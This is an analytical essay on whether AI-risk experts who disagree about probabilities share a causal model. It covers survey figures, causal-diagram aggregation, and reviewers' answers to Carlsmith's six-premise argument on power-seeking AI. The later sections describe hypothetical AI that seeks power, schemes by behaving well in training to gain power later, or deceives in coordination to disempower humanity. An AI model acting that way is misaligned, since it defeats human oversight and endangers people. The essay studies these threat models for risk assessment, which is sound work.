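# Do AI risk experts who disagree about probabilities share a causal model?

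## What it means for experts to share a causal model

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, such as the lasting disempowerment of humanity. Researchers and forecasters have given it probabilities from practically zero to near certainty. They may disagree because they have different causal models, or they may share a causal model and disagree only about how likely each step in it is. A causal model is a set of events or conditions, together with claims about which of them make others more or less likely.

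A much-quoted set of estimates comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a questionnaire for AI researchers that ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the same answers with those of language models. It reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the full range from 0% to 100%.

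Answers in the 2024 round also varied widely. A quarter were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%, according to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. A Czech news article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers, with only about a tenth of the people invited responding.

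Experts' estimates vary partly because they answer different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without specifying a period, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Because the periods and conditions differ, we can't tell from these estimates which man is more worried.

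Probability estimates depend just as much on how the outcome is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual, where a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a still lower threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and reports a median probability of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments). Those medians are close, but Kauk notes that superforecasters and domain experts differ by roughly a factor of ten on existential risk.

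A survey that collects one probability per person doesn't show how each person reached it. Two people can reason through the same steps and arrive at very different probabilities, or reach the same probability through different steps. The 2024 figures therefore don't justify the conclusion Hanania drew from them, that "the field can't agree on anything".

### The mental-models approach

The practical reason for separating the two kinds of disagreement comes from risk communication. *Risk Communication* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) sets out the mental-models approach, a method for deciding what to tell people about a hazard. The approach rests on the norm that a message should concentrate on what people need to know and do not already know. Communicators violate this norm "remarkably often", according to the book, because they write down what they know without finding out what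 their readers believe.

Researchers first turn what specialists know about the hazard into an influence diagram, a drawing of the causal model with arrows from each event or condition to the things it affects. Decision analysts had devised these diagrams to summarize uncertain decisions, and what belongs in one depends on the decision its audience faces. A diagram for people choosing whether to test their homes for a gas differs from one for people voting on a building code.

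Next, the researchers interview lay people, starting with open questions so that interviewees can bring up beliefs no expert would have thought to ask about. Morgan and colleagues treat these interviews as the critical first step in learning what people already know. The researchers then compare the interviews with the expert diagram, which serves as the reference model. Some lay beliefs match part of the diagram, others have no counterpart in it, and some parts of the diagram never come up. The researchers give a larger group a structured questionnaire to find out how common each belief is. They write a message only after these steps, aim it at the gaps and errors that matter for the decision, and test it on readers.

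This comparison needs an expert diagram but mostly doesn't need expert probabilities. If many interviewees believe an AI system must become conscious before it can endanger anyone, and the expert diagram has no such condition, the researchers can record the extra condition whether the experts put the danger at 1% or 50%. If interviewees never mention competition between developers, and the diagram has an arrow from competition to hasty deployment, that is also a gap at any probability. Probabilities become useful later, when someone has to choose which of twenty gaps to include in a two-page leaflet and wants to leave out the arrows that hardly matter.

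The method can still be used on AI risk if experts disagree widely about probabilities. If they disagree about the diagram, it can't be used, or the diagram's makers must at least mark the disputed parts. Otherwise a lay person who reasons exactly as one group of experts does would be marked wrong against another group's diagram. The method already depends on combining several people's knowledge. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* points out that individual scientists often know only part of the science that a decision requires. A climatologist's part and an economist's part, for example, have to fit together before anyone can be compared with a single diagram.

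### Nodes, links, signs and parameters

In a causal model, a node is one event or condition, such as "AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human survival". A link is a claim that one node directly affects another, drawn as an arrow from the first to the second. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows leading directly to it. The sign of a link is plus if the parent makes the other node more likely and minus if it makes it less likely. A parameter is a number in the model, usually the probability of a node given the state of its parents. The structure is everything except the parameters: the nodes, the links and their signs, and the way causes combine.

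The mathematics of such diagrams keeps structure and parameters apart. The probability of several things happening together always equals a product in which each event is conditional on all the events before it. A causal model shortens that product. Once the parents of a node have their values, the other earlier nodes make no further difference to it, and so each event needs to be conditional on its parents only. In the notation of Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*:

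Pr(v₁, …, vₘ) = Pr(v₁ | pa(V₁)) × Pr(v₂ | pa(V₂)) × … × Pr(vₘ | pa(Vₘ))

Here v₁ to vₘ are the values of the nodes V₁ to Vₘ, and pa(V₁) are the values of the parents of V₁. The arrows determine which conditions appear in each factor, and the experts' numbers go into the factors afterwards.

An invented three-step example shows how much experts who share a causal diagram can still disagree. Its nodes are *capable systems* (somebody builds AI systems that plan and act better than people), *conflicting goals* (such systems pursue goals that conflict with human survival) and *catastrophe* (humanity dies out or permanently loses control). An arrow with a plus sign runs from capable systems to conflicting goals, and another runs from conflicting goals to catastrophe. Two imaginary experts accept the diagram and assign their own probabilities to it.

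| Parameter | Worried expert | Unworried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Conflicting goals, given capable systems | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Catastrophe, given conflicting goals | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| Product | 0.198, or about 20% | 0.0011, or about 0.11% |

The two experts' final estimates differ by a factor of 176. They agree on the first step, but their estimates differ by a factor of 11 on conflicting goals and a factor of 16 on catastrophe, which multiply to 176. Neither has to think the other is confused about how the danger would arise. An argument of this form is called a premise chain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's case for taking power-seeking AI seriously is a longer example, with six premises.

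### Five levels of agreement

Experts can share more or less of such a model. It helps to distinguish five things on which they may agree.

| Agreement on | What the experts have in common | How two experts could fail to have it in the three-step example |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | The same events, under the same definitions | One counts a permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, the other only extinction |
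| Links | The same arrows, with the same signs | One thinks greater capability makes conflicting goals more likely; the other thinks more capable systems understand people's wishes better, which makes such goals less likely |
| Absent links | The same missing arrows | One thinks capable systems also endanger humanity directly, by provoking a war between states, whatever goals the systems have |
| Combination | The same rule for joining causes: all of them necessary, or any one enough | One thinks a catastrophe requires conflicting goals; the other thinks it can come about without them |
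| Numbers | The same probabilities | One puts conflicting goals at 0.55, the other at 0.05 |

Experts have to agree on the nodes first, because they cannot share an arrow between things that they define differently. Beyond that, they can agree at one level and disagree at another. Two experts may accept every arrow in a diagram while one of them wants to add three more. Two experts may also both put the overall risk at 10% and agree on nothing else.

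A causal diagram shows which factors contribute to an outcome but doesn't show how they combine. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, use an old philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. The diagram has an arrow from each throw to the shattering. Stopping only Suzy doesn't save the bottle, because Billy's rock will still break it, so an intervention has to stop both throws. If the bottle were tougher and broke only when both rocks hit it, the arrows would be the same, but stopping Suzy would be enough. People who agree on which things contribute to a disaster can therefore still disagree about what would prevent it.

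The combination rule also affects the totals, especially for the unworried expert. The products in the three-step example equal the whole risk only if a catastrophe cannot happen without conflicting goals. If both experts instead allow a 1% chance of catastrophe by some other route, such as human misuse of AI, in the cases where no conflicting goals arise, the worried expert's total rises from 19.8% to 20.3% and the unworried expert's rises from 0.11% to about 1.07%. The gap between them shrinks from a factor of 176 to a factor of 19. Ignoring other routes makes little difference to an expert with a high estimate along one path, but it may leave out most of the risk for an expert with a low one.

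### When agreement is empty

A shared structure sounds like a substantial finding, but it can amount to nothing, and there are several ways in which this happens.

Two experts can accept the same arrow in a causal diagram even if one of them thinks its effect is negligible. Under the definition that Alrajeh and colleagues use, a diagram has an arrow from one variable to another only if changing the first changes the second in at least one setting of all the other variables. An expert who gives catastrophe the same probability with and without conflicting goals has therefore removed the arrow from conflicting goals to catastrophe, even if he says he accepts the diagram. If his two probabilities are 0.0100 and 0.0101, the arrow remains by definition but makes no practical difference. A skeptic who grants that AI "could in principle" lead to disaster may be accepting only an arrow this weak.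 It would be a stretch to count that as common ground with someone who thinks the same arrow represents the main danger of the century.

A diagram can also have too many arrows to show whether experts agree. Three yes-or-no events can combine in eight ways, and seven probabilities are enough to describe any opinion about them, because the eight must sum to one. The three-step chain takes five numbers in its general form: one for capable systems, two for conflicting goals (with and without capable systems) and two for catastrophe (with and without conflicting goals). Adding the one missing arrow, from capable systems straight to catastrophe, raises the count to seven, so the diagram can fit any set of probabilities. Every expert could then use it whatever probabilities they gave, and their using it wouldn't show that they agree. The only thing left to agree on is the direction of the arrows,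 which adds little if everyone already accepts the same order of events in time.

Most of a diagram's content therefore lies in its absent arrows. Bradley and colleagues point out that the fewer links a group accepts, the more independence it imposes on the probabilities. A group that leaves out a disputed arrow sides with the experts who deny it, even if the group only means to keep to what everyone accepts, because on the usual reading a missing arrow means that there is no direct influence.

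Agreement on a causal diagram can also mean little when its nodes are vague or its steps are true by definition. Nearly everyone would accept a diagram in which "something goes wrong with AI" is followed by "society fails to cope", or the premise that an AI-caused catastrophe requires AI to exist.

Each point of agreement can be tested by asking which actual opinion it excludes. The three-step premise chain excludes some. Kauk's questions to language models used four categories of cause from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues: malicious use, competitive pressure, organizational failure, and loss of control over AI systems. Only loss of control fits naturally into a chain that runs through conflicting goals. An expert who fears engineered pandemics more than rogue systems would have to reject the chain as a full account of the risk, so it would be informative if such experts accepted it anyway.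 Agreement on signs also excludes some opinions. An expert who accepts a plus sign between two events has to raise their estimate of the later event's probability on learning that the earlier one has happened. If the estimate falls, the claimed agreement was mistaken.

### Why averaging the experts does not produce a shared model

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied what happens when a decision maker tries to combine several causal models into one. Bradley and colleagues take the case of an aid agency that asks three experts about famine in a region. All three name the same four variables: rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine. All think that rainfall is the main influence on yields and that poor yields lead to famine. They disagree about how conflict causes famine. One expert thinks it does so directly, another thinks it does so only by disrupting agriculture,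 which lowers yields, and the third thinks it does both. The experts therefore agree on the nodes and on some links, but disagree about which links are absent. They also agree that conflict contributes to famine, although no single link expresses this.

Bradley and colleagues show that averaging experts' probabilities without using their causal diagrams can destroy judgments that all the experts share. Suppose that two experts regard drought and political instability as independent, and that one gives each event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives each 0.2. Their probabilities for both events happening together are 0.64 and 0.04, which average to 0.34. But the averages for drought and for instability are 0.5 each, so if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The averaged probabilities therefore imply a correlation that both experts deny. With equal weights,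 averaging preserves independence only if the experts agree on the probability of at least one of the two events. Many other pooling rules, including the geometric average, have the same defect.

Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend that the group first agree on a diagram, then pool the experts' probabilities separately for each node given its parents and multiply the results. The order also matters in the three-step example. Averaging the two final estimates gives about 10%, while averaging each step and then multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.2125, or about 5.7%. Neither figure matches either expert's estimate, and a reader who saw only the 10% would not know that one of them had said 0.11%. Kauk found a similar case in practice. The median answer from the 241 language models he questioned was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He suspects that these answers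 reflect an average of human writing, shaped by the models' training, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

Settling on a diagram is harder than it sounds, because voting on each arrow can produce nonsense. Let one expert hold that poor yields cause famine and famine causes conflict, another that famine causes conflict and conflict causes poor yields, and a third that conflict causes poor yields and poor yields cause famine. Each arrow then has two votes out of three, and the majority's diagram runs in a circle from yields to famine to conflict and back to yields. Bradley and colleagues prove that this is no accident of the example. With three or more variables, no rule can do all of the following:

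- accept any combination of non-circular diagrams from the experts;
- always return a non-circular diagram;
- decide each arrow only from the experts' views on that arrow, without favoring yes or no;
- avoid handing the whole decision to one fixed expert.

If the experts agree on the order in which the events occur, and agree that causes precede their effects, combining their diagrams by vote cannot produce a cycle, however few votes an arrow needs. This should help with AI risk, where somebody must build a system before it can escape control. Where there is feedback, the diagram needs separate nodes for earlier and later events. For example, an accident may lead to regulation that slows later development, so earlier and later development need their own nodes. A high threshold for each arrow also prevents cycles. The share of experts who accept an arrow must exceed (m − 1)/m, where m is the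 number of nodes, so each arrow in a ten-node diagram needs the support of more than 90% of the experts. The combined diagram may then be very sparse, and its missing arrows would imply that some events are independent when the experts' views don't support that.

Voting on each arrow separately can also miss agreement. If every expert thinks one event leads to another, but each believes in a different intermediate step, no arrow gets more than a few votes and the combined diagram has no arrows. Bradley and colleagues mention this problem but offer no concrete solution. It could arise with AI, where people may agree that a race between developers raises the danger but disagree about whether it does so through skipped tests, stolen models or war.

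Experts can also supply numbers for a causal diagram they do not accept. Suppose an expert is asked for the probability of conflict given poor yields, but thinks that famine drives conflict and yields do not. He may treat poor yields as evidence about other conditions, imagine that someone lowers the yields from outside and estimate what would follow, or assume for the sake of the exercise that the diagram is right. These readings can give different numbers, and one cannot tell from the number alone which reading he used. A complete set of answers to a list of premises is therefore weak evidence that the expert shares the structure behind the list.

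### When two experts' models are compatible

Alrajeh and colleagues consider a policymaker who wants to know which intervention will work. They ask when two experts' models can both be right, instead of using voting. Each model has arrows and also equations, which determine each variable's exact value from the values of its parents. The experts can use different variables.

Two models are fully compatible if every variable they share has the same possible values in both, and if, for each of these variables, one model contains at least as much information about it as the other. Roughly, for one model to be at least as informative about an effect, three conditions must hold. First, the more detailed model may add intermediate steps between a cause and the effect, but among the variables in both models, the same ones must come immediately before the effect. Second, background factors in the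 more detailed model may influence the effect only through its direct causes in the simpler model. Third, setting all the other shared variables to the same values in both models must produce the same effect. When these conditions hold, the policymaker can merge the models by using the more informative expert's equation for each variable. Every conclusion that followed from either model still follows from the merged one.

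In the famine example, one expert thinks conflict affects famine only through crop yields, while a second thinks it also has a direct effect. Their models are incompatible because, with yields held fixed, conflict still affects famine in the second model but not in the first. A third expert accepts the direct effect and adds that government corruption causes the conflict. If the equations match, her model is compatible with the second expert's because it only adds a cause of conflict. Alrajeh and colleagues keep incompatible models separate. They have the policymaker spread her confidence over the models and ask how probable it is that a given intervention works. In their example, her initial confidence is 0.4 in the expert who denies the direct effect and 0.6 and 0.5 in the two who accept it, and the models with a direct effect end up with about 86% of the probability.

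By this standard, the two experts in the three-step example have compatible models only if their probabilities are not part of the rules that connect the nodes, because otherwise the rules differ. The rules can be written without probabilities. One would say, for example, that conflicting goals arise if somebody builds capable systems *and* aligning them turns out to be too hard. Both experts can accept that rule and still disagree about how likely alignment is to be too hard. They then share the whole model and differ about a background condition. This interpretation is useful only if they have the same condition in mind and would accept the same evidence as relevant to it.

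Full compatibility is a strict test, and Alrajeh and colleagues concede that real experts often fail it. Their own example concerns Islamic radicalization in prisons, reconstructed from a study of one institution in Pennsylvania and of the Texas system. <br>

The accounts of prisons in Pennsylvania and Texas both make radicalization depend on the same three things: order in the prison, a boundary between the prison and radicalizing communities outside, and the leadership's sense of mission. They differ on what affects order. In the Pennsylvania account, order depends on corruption, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam. In the Texas account, it depends on rapid growth in inmate numbers, the use of inmates to keep order, and deprivation. Alrajeh and colleagues observe that the experts may not actually disagree, since each may have looked at different variables. They define a weaker,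 partial compatibility for such cases and show how to divide models into parts, so that a policymaker can confine a conflict to one part and merge the rest. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2020) extends the idea to experts whose diagrams differ even over shared variables because they specialize in different things.

The difference between leaving out an arrow and denying the causal link it represents matters a good deal for AI risk. A machine-learning researcher who writes about conflicting goals and never mentions war between states may think war is irrelevant, or may consider it outside her subject. Her published argument looks the same in either case, so until someone asks her directly, a missing arrow in a diagram drawn from her writing is weak evidence of what she believes.

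All of this formal work assumes that experts mean the same thing by each node. Alrajeh and colleagues state this assumption and say that their method does not handle cases where experts use the same variable for different phenomena. The assumption is harmless for a variable like rainfall. But "catastrophe" means a million deaths in one study of AI experts and the end of human control in another, so researchers have to check which meaning each expert has in mind before comparing the arrows in their models.

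## Reviewers of Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. The report, public as a draft since April 2021, splits the argument that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to estimate the same probabilities, and twelve of them agreed to make their answers public. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The reviewers also gave reasons, so we can check how much of their disagreement comes from using different models rather than different numbers in the same model.

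### The premises and their product

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means having a model of the world accurate enough to predict what the system could do with power over people.

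| Premise | Claim, each supposing the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
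| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would adjust it upward for scenarios that break one of the premises. His low estimate was about 0.1% and his high estimate about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note to the abstract saying that his estimate had gone up, and *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, puts the new figure above 10%. The abstract kept the six premises, so Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate without changing his model.

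Instrumental convergence connects the third and fourth premises to the rest. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner whose goals differ from ours is likely to seek power. Much of the reviewers' disagreement concerns this idea.

### What the reviewers answered

Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the reviews with his replies and a summary. Two of the twelve reviewers stayed anonymous, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, so the answers are not all from the same moment and all are now several years old. (Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the premises to 21 superforecasters, with an extra question on whether splitting an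 argument into stages biases the result.)

Ben Garfinkel's *Alignment report reviewer questions* contains the full form that reviewers filled in. The form asked them whether the report's framing made sense, whether they found each part of the argument persuasive, and what "rough probability" they would give each premise. It ended by asking for the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises hold. The instructions asked only for a loose sense of each reviewer's view.

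The table below gives the answers in percent, from the highest total to the lowest. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered a three-premise version of the argument. He picked the six figures in his row quickly, for comparison.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | >77 | Multiplying many steps makes the risk look too small |
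| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 | AI will come sooner, and useful warnings may not |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | The argument should ask what would make the world safe |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 | Aligned AIs could balance misaligned ones |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | Biases, as well as costs and benefits, drive deployment |
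| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | (for comparison) |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | Large failures are easier to avoid |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 | Building such systems requires understanding their goals |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | Early warnings and feedback will prevent large failures |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | Society would correct the failures |
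| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | Power-seeking may be easy to train away |
| Anonymous academic | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | <1 | <0.1 | <0.001 | The framing neglects human misuse |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | Nobody has given a good argument that AIs will seek power |

Reviewers agreed most about incentives, where only David Thorstad gave a probability below 50%. They also mostly agreed that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The anonymous academic gave the one very low answer on that premise, but may have misread it. The same reviewer's answer on timelines could mean more than 99% or more than 0.99%. Reviewers differed most on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, with answers ranging from below 1% to 90% or more.

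### Why a completed form is weak evidence of a shared model

Reviewers can assign probabilities to all six premises whatever they believe about causes, because multiplying conditional probabilities works for any set of beliefs. For example, one reviewer can give premise 3 a low probability because they think misaligned systems would have no reason to seek power, while another can do so because they think these systems would have strong reasons to seek power but expect engineers to train that behavior out of them.

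The form didn't ask reviewers about Carlsmith's causal claim that most of the danger from power-seeking AI comes from scenarios in which all six premises hold. In reply to Soares, he said that scenarios which skip a premise probably don't come close to making up more than half of the danger. Lifland volunteered that his 30% would rise to between 35% and 40% if it covered every catastrophe involving AI. We can't tell from the other reviewers' totals whether they feared some other route. Thorstad's 0.00002%, for example, covers only the path through the six premises, so he could consistently worry a great deal about terrorists using AI.

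People can also give a premise the same probability for different reasons. Carlsmith, Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner all gave the incentives premise 80%. Carlsmith had offered three reasons for it: planning is useful, the available techniques may lead to planning systems anyway, and planning may emerge as a by-product of sophistication. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Aschenbrenner put most weight on usefulness. Garfinkel doubted that planners are inherently more useful than other systems, since a system with enough experience could learn any behavior that planning could produce. He based his 80% mainly on the point about available techniques.

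Garfinkel and Carlsmith both gave 80% to a premise about systems that plan, but this isn't much agreement, because they disagreed about which systems plan. For Garfinkel, a system plans when it uses simulations to improve its way of acting, without new experience of the world. Carlsmith only required that it choose an action by modeling what the action would lead to. Garfinkel thought that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, doesn't plan without the search that lets it try out moves in advance, because extra time to think wouldn't improve the remaining network's move. Under Carlsmith's definition, a network of this kind could in principle plan within a single pass. They continued the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power seeking AI an existential risk?"* on the forum LessWrong, where Garfinkel wrote that they still hadn't managed to understand each other's views.

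In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says he will depart from Carlsmith's definitions and use his own concept of a dangerous system, one that can think long and deeply enough to reach very destructive technology. He expects this to make little difference but warns that it might explain some of the apparent disagreement.

Reviewers could write objections to the framing under each question, and those comments are better evidence about their causal models than their probabilities are. But a reviewer who didn't object to a step may have accepted it only to fill in the form. Open Philanthropy also chose whom to ask, so we can't use the proportion of reviewers who raised a point to estimate how common it is among experts.

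### Sorting the objections

Carlsmith's summary condenses each review into a short list of objections. The lists contain 56 objections, counting each distinct complaint once and counting a bare statement that some premises deserve higher or lower probabilities once for each premise. The objections can be sorted by the level of the causal model they concern.

| What the objection disputes | Count | Objections |
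|---|---|---|
| A number | 26 | Timelines (5), incentives (3), alignment difficulty (6), deployment and what follows it (11), how far to defer to pessimists (1) |
| A missing node | 11 | Levinstein: the balance of power among AIs, humans handing over power voluntarily, human advantages other than intelligence. Nanda: biases, warning shots. Soares: how fast capability jumps, how easily one system could dominate. Aschenbrenner: sudden jumps or coordinated deception. Anonymous academic: misuse as a related danger, misuse as a source of warnings, the wider technology of the time |
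| An ill-defined node | 8 | Garfinkel: planning, objectives, systems made of many modules. Thorstad: planning, strategic awareness. Lifland: strategic awareness. Anonymous academic: APS systems. Aschenbrenner: disempowerment |
| A link | 4 | Garfinkel and Thorstad: from misaligned goals to power-seeking. Wallace and the anonymous engineer: from capability to misalignment |
| How causes combine | 5 | Soares: the effect of multiplying stages, and what survival requires. Kokotajlo: the effect of multiplying stages. Lifland: what safety requires, and routes the premises leave out |
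| None of these | 2 | Nanda wanted more discussion of timelines, and the anonymous engineer a simpler argument |

Just under half of the 26 objections are only about numbers. This count is rough, since seven of the objections come from Daniel Kokotajlo and another reader would classify several differently. It also treats a passing request the same as an objection that would overturn the argument.

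Most of the structural objections are compatible with the causal links in Carlsmith's model. Neel Nanda wanted warning shots, meaning alarming but survivable accidents, as a separate variable. This could be added between high-impact failures and disempowerment without removing anything from the model. Levinstein's balance of power among AIs would be another influence on disempowerment. Both additions would make the same model more detailed.

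Unclear nodes are a more serious problem. Seven of the eight complaints are about what counts as an APS system, and every premise depends on that definition. Until reviewers agree on it, nobody can tell whether two reviewers who answer premise 3 differently are disagreeing about the same systems.

### Objections that are hard to place

Garfinkel accepted one version of instrumental convergence, that for the vast majority of possible goals, the best plan would include harmful grabs for power. But he doubted this meant that real misaligned systems would seek power. He gave the example of a misaligned system that doesn't. People train it with a lot of negative feedback for violence, and some for walking through a door marked as a fire exit. The training site has only one such door. Somewhere else, the system uses other fire exits, against its designers' wishes, but remains non-violent.

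He added an example of an action that is useful for almost every goal and still easy to train away. A toy car can either switch its engine on or leave it off. Switching it on opens up almost every possible future path, so it helps with nearly any goal. Trainers could still easily teach the car to leave the engine off, and adding more speeds would make the engine even more useful without making the training harder.

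Carlsmith found both examples helpful, but he worried mainly about systems that plan. Suppose training gives a system the goal of learning as much science as possible. If the system understands its situation, it may see that behaving well for now will win it the freedom to take power later. Its trainers would then reward the good behavior and so strengthen the scheming behind it. Carlsmith also conceded that much depends on instrumental convergence, writing that "things are really looking up" if it is false.

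The table counts both Garfinkel and Thorstad as disputing the link in premise 3, but only Thorstad's answers amount to leaving it out. Garfinkel gave the premise a probability of 15% against Carlsmith's 40%, as one would expect from someone who thinks the link is weaker than Carlsmith does. Thorstad gave it 0.1%, and his later work identifies the step he doubts. *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the inference that the agent will pursue power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that no leading defense establishes instrumental convergence in the strong form that Carlsmith's argument needs. But a missing proof is a reason to be unsure about the link, and 0.1% is a very confident estimate.

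David Wallace suspected that nobody could build APS systems without understanding their goals and motivations. The anonymous engineer similarly thought that further gains in capability might require better control over how AI systems make decisions. On this view, the arrival of APS systems would be good news about alignment, because it would show that people had learned how such systems work. This changes the sign of the causal link between APS systems and alignment. Yet Wallace's objection hardly shows in his probability for premise 3, which was 30% compared with Carlsmith's 40%, and the engineer's probability was 80%, twice as high as Carlsmith's.

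Aschenbrenner thought society would correct AI failures as it restrains other dangerous agents. His example was China, a powerful and probably power-seeking agent that competition keeps in check. He concluded that a takeover would need either a sudden jump in one system's abilities or long-running deception by many systems at once. Carlsmith replied that his own argument needs neither. Humans compete with one another and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a group. AI systems could likewise compete with one another while people fell behind all of them.

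This looks like a structural dispute, because Aschenbrenner adds a necessary condition that Carlsmith rejects. But a small difference in optimism could also explain why Aschenbrenner gave disempowerment 20% and Carlsmith 40%. The table lists the sudden jump and the coordinated deception as missing nodes, though they would fit equally well under how causes combine.

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith also disagreed about why people would lose power. Aschenbrenner expected people to fight hard against any AI with terrible goals, and to win. He thought an AI that did take over would therefore probably be one that people hadn't minded much, such as a system that maximized economic output and neglected opera. He put the chance that such a takeover would be a catastrophe at 50%. Carlsmith thought that in most takeovers people would want to stop the AI and fail. To show this difference, a diagram would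 need a node for how bad the AI's goals are, with one arrow to how hard people resist and another to how bad the outcome is. Aschenbrenner said his point was probably mostly a problem with the framing of disempowerment.

In at least one case, an apparent dispute over a causal link disappeared on closer questioning. Soares predicted that society would waste any warning shot, just as the coronavirus pandemic hadn't led to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith asked about an AI that tried to kill everyone with a biological weapon, killed 50 million people, and was stopped only by shutting down the internet. He expected bans and even threats of war to follow. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he didn't expect one because he thought few systems would be able to kill millions of people but not everyone. So both accept that a big enough warning could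 change policy, but they disagree about how likely such a warning is.

### Which premises produce the gap

Where a reviewer's total equals the product of the six answers, we can calculate how much each premise contributes to the gap between two reviewers. Let one reviewer give the premises probabilities a₁ to a₆ and the other b₁ to b₆. The ratio of their totals is the product of the six ratios, and logarithms turn that product into a sum:

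log(A / B) = log(a₁ / b₁) + log(a₂ / b₂) + … + log(a₆ / b₆)

Here A and B are the totals. Dividing each term on the right by log(A / B) gives the share of the gap that comes from that term's premise. Lifland and Garfinkel are a suitable pair because their totals match the products of their premise probabilities.

| Premise | Lifland | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.17 | 18% |
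| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.00 | 37% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.80 | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 23% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 5% |
| Total | 30.0% | 0.405% | 74.1 | 100% |

The two men differ most on alignment difficulty, followed by disempowerment and timelines, but by no more than a factor of five on any premise. Lifland gives the higher probability on all six, so the differences compound to a factor of 74.

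The calculation can show that a reviewer's own account of a disagreement is incomplete. Aschenbrenner named correction (the disempowerment premise) and catastrophe as his two main differences with Carlsmith. He gave the same answers as Carlsmith on incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, so the roughly tenfold gap between their estimates comes entirely from the other three premises. Timelines contribute 42% of it, disempowerment 30% and catastrophe 28%. The two differences he named account for 58% of the gap, but the largest single share comes from his view that AI of this kind is further off.

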